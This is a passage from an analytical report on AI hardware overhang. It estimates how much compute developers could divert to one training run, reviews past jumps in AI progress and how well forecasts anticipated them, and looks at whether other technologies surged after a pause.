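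Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million if each request included 128,000 tokens of input. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest speed the estimate allows, that is enough to run between 14 million and 570 million copies of the model. Agents process a lot of input, so the low end is probably the better guide.

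### The shortage

Demand has grown even faster. The number of tokens that Google processes has risen about tenfold a year, as has the total for all providers. In May, Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow only 3.4-fold a year.

Rising prices are another sign that AI chips are scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, demand for H100s held firm or strengthened in late 2025, although people in the industry had expected rents to drop considerably as Nvidia's much cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips arrived. By May 2026, an hour on an AI chip cost about 30 per cent more than at the start of the year. Memory is scarce too. In the Second Thoughts essay, Steve Newman cited an analyst's forecast that AI would take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. Laptops and phones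 had already become more expensive as a result.

The token figures are the weakest part of this evidence because they combine tokens from small and large models, which differ enormously in cost, and because providers changed their prices over the same period. By one estimate, AI services worldwide processed a total of about 5 billion input and output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have handled that with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, if the requests were short or medium-length. The shortage is most severe for agents that work through very long documents or large programs.

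### Can there be a shortage and an overhang?

There can be an overhang even during a shortage, because a company can turn customers away and still use only a small part of its chips for its largest run. The shortage makes diversion more expensive, since each chip taken from a customer costs more in lost sales, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips.

Some computing power was unused even while other developers were looking for chips. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that SpaceX, the Elon Musk company that had absorbed xAI, described its lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity".

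Colossus 1 could do as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training run, the largest so far, in about three months. A developer that could assign ten times as many chips (3 million H100-equivalents) to one run could do ten times as much in the same time.

### Chips that serve customers

OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Diverting the second half would have roughly doubled its compute for research and training.

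Anthropic would have gained less. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, so diverting all the inference compute would have increased its compute for research and training by about two thirds. But some customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that a developer may be unable to move the chips serving those customers to research. Excluding those chips, which made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute, the increase would have been about half.

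A developer could probably make the switch in days, since the chips already run its own software, though no developer has published a test. Chips set up for inference can also do a lot of the work of modern training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts practice problems repeatedly, and the software adjusts it to favour whatever worked. Most of that computation goes into generating answers, which the chips already do for customers.

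Lost revenue is a much bigger obstacle. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue in August at more than $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. Three months without customers would cost it about $10 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that the company has committed to paying cloud companies billions more, while its customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic cut its customers off, it would still have to pay for the chips, and some customers might never come back.

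A company is therefore more likely to divert only part of its inference compute. Anthropic already lowers usage limits during busy hours and rewards customers for working during quiet hours. If OpenAI moved a fifth of its inference chips to research, its research compute would grow by a fifth, and outsiders might not notice, because developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

### The experiment budget

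A developer's largest training run uses only a small part of its research compute. In 2025 Epoch AI analysed OpenAI's 2024 spending, using figures from investor documents that journalists had seen. It added the $3 billion that OpenAI had labelled as training to an estimated $2 billion of research compute, for a total of about $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the *final runs*, which directly produced released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

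All the final runs together cost about $500 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put this at 9.6 per cent of spending on R&D compute. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they joined the stock market. The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models that they never released.

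Denain and Wu warn that spending isn't the same as computation, because a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Experiments waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Chips moved from experiments to a well-run training job would waste less time, which is an argument for using the spending figures to measure an overhang.

How much a company could enlarge a training run depends more on how many chips it has at one time than on how much it spends in a year. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and nearly 400,000 at the end of 2024, so it had perhaps 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 cluster was then between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips, so adding all the others, including those serving customers, would have made the run only two to five times as large.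 The tenfold increase suggested by OpenAI's figures is higher because it compares a whole year's spending with runs that lasted a few months.

The gap looks wider now. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If its compute grows three- or fourfold in 2026, as its spending plans suggest, it will end the year with between 5 and 7 million. If half of that still goes to research, it could perform roughly 9 to 12 times the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra in three months, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. In reinforcement learning, chips often run at 20 per cent or less, which would cut the factor to 6 at most.

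Networking limits how much computing power could be diverted to a single run, because the chips are in many different places. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as the largest known AI data centre. On its own, it could do about five times GPT-6 Astra's computation in three months, and a larger run would have to link several sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Other companies may manage better. Single sites are also growing fast, and by Epoch AI's count the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

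A developer would also lose the experiments. It could make one such jump using ideas it had already tested, but would have few new ones ready for a second.

### Chips that belong to someone else

The Colossus 1 lease shows how fast a large block of compute can change hands. The companies signed the lease in May 2026, and Anthropic's access grew through May and June. The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic meant to use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers, which could free more of its other chips for research. But the leased 300,000 H100-equivalents equaled only a quarter of the 1.2 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it had by May.

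Contracts limit how quickly computing power can be diverted. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), described a contract with Anthropic that cost $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could end on 90 days' notice. By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither company could give notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX therefore could not take its chips back for a large run of its own until April 2027 at the earliest.

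Google signed a similar lease in June, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029 (*SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, The Straits Times, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue from renting compute to these two competitors, while Musk sidelines some of the company's own AI projects. Other developers with plenty of chips and few customers might make the same choice.

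The theoretical limit is much higher. Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-equipped developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in use. The other 10 million ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media, robotics, biology research and much else. If OpenAI had taken them all, it would have had nearly seven times as much compute as it did. Nobody knows how many of the owners would sell, or at what price.

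Even a merger of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two developers with the most compute, would have given them only about 1.9 times as much as OpenAI had alone. This estimate is rough because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products, so DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Buying new chips takes longer. Epoch AI estimated that a company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but needs about six months to buy tens of thousands and one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. By these estimates, much of that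 money won't produce chips before 2028.

### A national pool

A government could combine the chips of several companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, considered a US project that pooled private AI hardware and spent the same share of national income as the Apollo moon programme did, about $244 billion a year. They concluded that by the end of 2027 the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

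Most of that increase would come from three years of buying chips, and only a small part from pooling compute. In a note, Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Newer figures suggest a slightly smaller gain. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped developers, all American-owned, together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. A government could also requisition chips from cloud companies and other businesses, which would increase the gain.

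Berg and Ho thought electricity would not be a serious obstacle. Their project needed 27 million H100-equivalents, and they calculated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could speed up the work with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

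The power estimate looks too low. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents needed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and at that rate 27 million would need about 30 gigawatts. Berg and Ho assumed that chips would become more efficient, which explains part of the difference. But they also seem to have assumed that chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed draw only 40 per cent of their full power. A chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity.

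Pooling existing chips would require little new power if the chips stayed where they are, but engineers would have to link data centres that belong to different companies and contain different kinds of chips. SpaceX couldn't easily link its own data centres. The government would also have to get the hardware from its current users, by agreement or by law, and nobody has estimated how long that would take. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but could also cut off the project's supply of new chips.

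### Adding the reserves together

These reserves overlap, so multiplying all the factors together would overstate the computing power available. A developer that used both its research chips and the chips that serve its customers would be using everything it had. For OpenAI at the end of 2026, that would allow a three-month training run about 17 to 23 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. If the other four developers had grown at the same pace and all five pooled their chips, the factor would be 60 to 80. That figure would already include any chips the developers leased from one another.

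Diverting research chips alone could increase training compute tenfold, which would normally take about nineteen months at the recent rate of growth. The delays in the table cover only the time needed to get the chips. The training run would take about three more months.

| Reserve | Factor | Delay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 1.5 to 2 times a developer's research compute (estimate from 2025 data) | Probably days (untested) | Lost revenue, about $10 billion in three months for OpenAI; chips that cloud partners control |
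| Experiment budget | 9 to 12 times the largest run so far (estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2026); about 5 times at the largest single site | Unknown; perhaps days at one site, longer across several | Networking; loss of the experiments |
| Leases and mergers | At most 1.25 times Anthropic's compute from Colossus 1; about 1.9 times OpenAI's from a merger with Google DeepMind (estimate); total on offer unknown | One to two months for Colossus 1; unknown for a merger | Existing contracts; owners' own needs; price |
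| National pool of existing chips | 3.5 to 5 times the best-equipped developer's compute (estimate) | Unknown | Legal authority; linking different companies' sites |

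## Has spare hardware caused jumps in AI before, and did anyone foresee them?

Spare hardware contributed to fast advances in AI in 2012, 2020 and 2024. Each time, the chips were already on sale, but either no method could use them or no company had been willing to pay for a larger training run. Chess programs wasted most of their hardware's power for years, but their progress was still gradual. The questions for each case are whether AI developers had hardware they weren't using or could have diverted, whether capability departed from its earlier trend, and whether anyone predicted it.

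### Chess

In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 chips built for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum writer hippke (2020) worked out how small a computer could have beaten him with modern software.

hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, and ran 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. A chess program searches through possible continuations, so a limit on the number of positions it may examine has much the same effect as a slower machine. Old benchmark results then allowed hippke to convert each limit into a processor speed, and each speed into a year.

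Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on 2019 hardware and would still have had about 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop computer, according to hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 processor that went on sale in 1994 could run 70 million. With the right software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have beaten Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did. The gap between Stockfish and the best programs of the day was, at its widest, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

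The dates could be off by two years and the compute figures by up to 50 per cent, which matters little when the gap is a factor of 100 or more. A more serious problem is that hippke left the memory at modern levels, when a 1994 computer had far less. Another is that Stockfish's developers tune it by having versions of the program play each other in huge numbers of test games, which nobody could have done on 1994 machines. Programmers at the time could not have closed the whole gap, because developing some of the software required later hardware.

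This large overhang in chess didn't produce a jump. Computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Search methods improved in many small steps, and programmers used each improvement as soon as they had it. In the best-known early forecast, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 39.

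hippke guessed that future algorithms would get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware in other fields too. One board game is thin support for that. Even within chess, a program based on a neural network, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor.

### Image recognition in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. The five best guesses of their neural network, AlexNet, missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. This was a clear break from the trend, as the winning error rate had fallen by less than three percentage points the year before.

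The team trained AlexNet in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards, which were designed for video games and cost about $500 each. The cards had been on sale since 2010, and researchers had known the basic type of network since the 1980s. The training data, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, was only a few years old. The hardware was easy to divert from its original purpose, but it had not been available for long. A researcher with the same idea in 2005 would not have had these cards or photographs.

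Hans Moravec, one of the AI researchers whose argument Shulman and Sandberg examined, had foreseen something like this. In a comment on Jones (2020), *Are we in an AI overhang?*, the essayist gwern explained that Moravec, in a forecast made around 1998, assumed nobody would give AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had proved itself. The field would therefore have to wait until a graduate student could buy enough computing power for about $1,000, which is what two of those cards cost. The match is impressive, but gwern picked out the forecast afterwards, and it concerned the price of hardware. Moravec did not predict in it that the breakthrough would come in image recognition.

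### GPT-3 and the forecast of projects 100 times larger

GPT-3 depended much less on a new idea. Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that when OpenAI announced it in May 2020, it was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Most people, gwern included, were surprised that performance kept improving with such a large increase in size.

Andy Jones estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, or 500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for a year. That was about 1 per cent of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a single quarter. Plenty of companies could have afforded it, and gwern noted that such sums were trivial compared with what others had invested in the game-playing system AlphaGo or in Waymo's self-driving cars. Google had also invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses. Gwern thought Google's researchers were too focused on products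 to gamble on scale, while its sister laboratory DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, modelled on the brain. OpenAI had less money but bet on scale, although the others thought this foolish.

In July 2020, Jones predicted that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". Jones also considered possible obstacles, including a shortage of training text and the difficulty of connecting so many chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so each could afford a $1 billion training run. By these figures, one project of that size would have needed as many chips as Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. The companies had the money, but they would have had to buy or divert most of the hardware.

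Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones called the original post "shrill" and conceded that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". Jones had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 just as strongly, but convincing those who controlled the budgets turned out to be much harder than expected. Jones still believed the overhang was several orders of magnitude.

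After GPT-3, training compute kept growing at about its usual rate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 64 times as much as GPT-3. The two announcements were 34 months apart, and at the long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year, training compute would have grown 62-fold in that time. Jones was right that companies could pay for far larger models, but wrong about how soon they would. By 2022, gwern thought that both Google and DeepMind had moved "enormously" towards scaling, so they had taken roughly two years to change their minds.

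### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning after the usual *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI attributed the gain to a major new method rather than a large increase in training compute.

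The new stage used little compute at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model called R1 that performed about as well as o1. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so a leading developer could make this stage more than 100 times larger without exceeding the budget of a normal run. If a stage takes 1 per cent of a run's compute, making it ten times as large adds only 9 per cent to the total.

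This was a training overhang that developers already had the budget to use, and they began using it within months. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much reasoning compute. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies were at a "crossover point", where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the new training stage was enough for huge gains.

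Epoch AI later found that capabilities had also accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of these measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on the index. At the pace of 2025, a 22-point gain would take about a year and a half.

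According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Many people attributed the later speed-up to AI coding agents helping Anthropic's engineers. nostalgebraist suspected instead that Anthropic had moved to large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. If so, each company sped up once, when it began to exploit the same overhang.

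Once the method was public, its growth was easy to predict. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI correctly predicted that much better results were likely as developers raised their reinforcement-learning budgets by a few orders of magnitude, and its researcher Ege Erdil was right to expect faster progress in 2025. Epoch AI also calculated that if compute for the reasoning stage grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the size of the whole training budget within about a year. It could then grow no faster than the budget, which was growing about fourfold a year.

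Others expected progress in capability to slow with it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, found that developers had to increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute on its answers. Developers had been able to make such increases only because they started with so little reinforcement-learning compute. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that the length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there was little sign of this by late 2026.

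### The advances of 2026

In September 2026 an OpenAI model appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions, rose from about 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

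General capability also seems to have run ahead of its trend, but by less. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that pace it would have reached about 169 by early November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Stewart also reported that this score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The five points between the projected and actual scores amount to about four months of progress, but the index isn't that precise. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.3 Codex, one of the record-holders, is about six points wide.

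GPT-6 Astra's jump in mathematics was real and very large, but it did not extend to everything else. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On another general index, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it only equalled its predecessor, although it needed a third as many tokens for coding tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee there.

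The most striking break is in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to early 2026. METR's researchers saw no such break in the capability indexes. Their tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

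The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks spare hardware was part of the cause of this jump. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. When OpenAI fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then run several larger training runs in quick succession on hardware it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is consistent with this account, since it credits "years of research and big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

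The compute figures are consistent with catching up. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips and the length of the run, training GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed. GPT-6 Astra, which came out 18 months later, took 9.4 × 10²⁶, or between 1.6 and 8 times as much. Compute usually grows about ninefold over 18 months, so OpenAI's largest run was at or below the long-run trend, even though its stock of chips had more than quadrupled in 2025 alone. Hardware alone can't explain a sevenfold acceleration in loss, unless the models in between were much smaller than GPT-4.5.

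A third possibility is that AI systems sped up the research. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. That judgement predates the year's strongest models.

The public evidence isn't enough to separate these causes. METR's chart plots loss against release date, but a chart of loss against training compute would be much more informative. If the new models were further along the same curve as the old ones, the improvement would have come from larger runs. If they were well below the curve, it would have come from better methods. Even that chart wouldn't be enough to explain the results in mathematics, because much of the improvement there may have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models work on a problem for longer.

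### How good were the forecasts?

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

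Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted AI progress over 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, and one was too high.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
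| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
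| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 (formal validation pending) |

The people in the survey were not typical. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also predicted only a year ahead, and many had already seen o3's first results. People who extended the current trend did well under those conditions.

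The misses Todd lists aren't independent, so they are a little less damning than they look. A forecaster who doubted in early 2025 that the faster trend from reasoning models would last was bound to forecast too low on mathematics, programming and task length. Todd made this mistake, often forecasting a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

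Hardly anyone predicted the results in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### What can be projected, and what can't?

Chip deliveries and electricity supply are relatively easy to project because they take so long to arrange. A chip factory that opens in 2028 is already under construction, and so are most of the largest data centres that will be running by then. But hardware forecasts also depend on what companies decide to order, and few people foresaw the success of ChatGPT, which set off the rush of orders in 2023.

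The average pace of algorithmic progress is also fairly regular, and the three estimates of it listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are nearly the same. But a forecaster can't use this average to predict which method will work next, or when. It would not have helped predict that reinforcement learning would suddenly start working well in 2024. Companies' decisions are no easier to predict. Jones knew what GPT-3 cost and what Google could afford, but was still wrong by years about when Google would be willing to spend the money.

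Steady inputs can lead to surprising outputs partly because of how people measure the outputs. Suppose an AI system's odds of solving a problem rise fivefold every six months. Its benchmark score would go from 2 per cent to 9, 34, 72 and 93 per cent over two years. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect about 31 per cent after two years. Todd admitted to a version of this error, not having appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

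Yet the odds have not risen steadily. On FrontierMath, the best score went from 2 per cent to 24 per cent when OpenAI announced o3, which multiplied the odds by about 15. The odds only doubled over 2025, then rose about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026. The supply of new chips grew at about the same rate throughout. Developers also wait months to release some models, so outsiders may learn of several improvements at once.

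Asking forecasters for only a single best guess makes surprises more common. If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that somebody finds a method as important as reasoning training, a forecaster's best guess each year will be that nobody does, and this will be right in most years. Over five years, however, the chance of at least one such breakthrough is about 56 per cent, so the forecaster is more likely than not to miss one.

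Estimating how large a jump could be is more realistic than predicting when it will happen. In 2023 nobody outside the leading companies could have said when reasoning training would start to work. Once it did, the published details of R1 showed that developers could enlarge that stage more than a hundredfold. Similarly, the number of chips OpenAI has limits the size of its next jump, but we can't tell from that number whether its managers will ever give up their experiments to make the jump.

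## Do other technologies show the same pattern?

Other technologies offer little evidence that progress leaps forward when a pause ends, although few of them are a fair test. None of the jumps in AI between 2012 and 2026 followed a ban, so evidence about what happens after one has to come from other fields.

### The AI Impacts study

The main attempt to find overhangs in other technologies is Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which AI Impacts published in December 2023. Heninger looked at technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips and cars depend on engines. An overhang would develop if something stopped progress in the technology while the input kept improving. Once the obstacle was gone, the technology would progress very fast until it returned to its old trend. Heninger kept the definition loose so as not to miss any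 examples. Progress could mean lower costs, higher output or better performance, and a country's general industrial capacity could count as an input.

The pause had to come from outside the technology, for example from a war or a law. Engineers often get stuck and then speed up when they find a better design, but these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a government forbids work and later allows it again.

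Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a steady rise followed by a flat stretch and then a steep return to the earlier trend, and checked what had caused the flat stretch. The graphs came from the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled. Heninger also looked at technologies that a government had banned and later permitted.

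The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when factories switched to other work because of the Second World War. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record for the first time in 1963. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record's growth jumped from 1.8 miles per hour each year to 164. This rapid growth lasted two years, left the record slightly below the pre-war trend, and was followed by another pause. Heninger suspected that someone would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

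Optical cables match the expected shape even better, since their capacity rose, stalled and then quickly returned to the old trend. But the stall was technical. Most new generations of cable had required one major design change, while the one that followed the stall required three to work together. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, each starting with a new design. Heninger excluded both technologies because the causes were technical. That makes sense in a study of bans, but these cases are the closest to the situation in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, in which AI researchers lack an idea while hardware improves. The study therefore provides little evidence about insight overhangs.

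Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, lasted from 1920 to 1933. During that time, American industry became more efficient, and foreign brewers and distillers kept working. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcoholic drinks before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly, but the country was also in the Great Depression.

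Heninger's last example was what people expect from loosening the safety rules for nuclear power. The cost of building American nuclear power stations fell quickly in the 1960s, then rose as the rules became stricter. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs to a tenth of today's, while a full return to the 1960s trend would cut them to a millionth. One reader of the study replied that nuclear power does have an overhang of unused reactor designs, and that looser rules would bring slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce, then faster growth.

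Heninger accepted that an overhang was plausible enough to worry about, but concluded that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. One suggested reason is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. A ban can also discourage investors and students, and people who have moved to other careers are slow to come back.

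These are good reasons to doubt that a pause would end cleanly, but they don't show that progress would be gradual if a pause did end that way. The study also doesn't report how many of the graphs contained a pause with an outside cause. One partial match would be fairly strong evidence for overhangs if there were only three such graphs, but strong evidence against them if there were fifty.

### Warships after the naval treaties

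Readers of the study proposed a stronger example. In the Washington Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, and that no replacement could exceed 35,000 tons. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that in 1930 the powers extended the break in construction to the end of 1936.

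One reader pointed out that the US Navy then grew nearly sixfold, from 1.96 million tons in 1940 to 11.27 million in 1945. Aircraft had improved so much during the treaty years that a new aircraft carrier was far more powerful than one from the 1920s. Carriers therefore look like a technology that was held back while its main input, aircraft, improved.

Heninger, who had not considered the treaties, looked for data. Figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011 seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for any other great power. The blogger "bean", who writes Naval Gazing, then persuaded Heninger not to trust these figures. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also came to think that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and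 decided that the study's conclusion needed little change.

*Power at Sea*, by Crisher and Souva, describes a dataset that covers the same years and is meant to include only active warships above a minimum size, so some of these objections may not apply to it. The dataset's compilers warn that tonnage is a poor guide to how well a navy would fight.

Official counts of American ships avoid some of these problems. The figures below come from Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Ship Force Levels*.

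| Active US ships | July 1923 | June 1939 | December 1941 | August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
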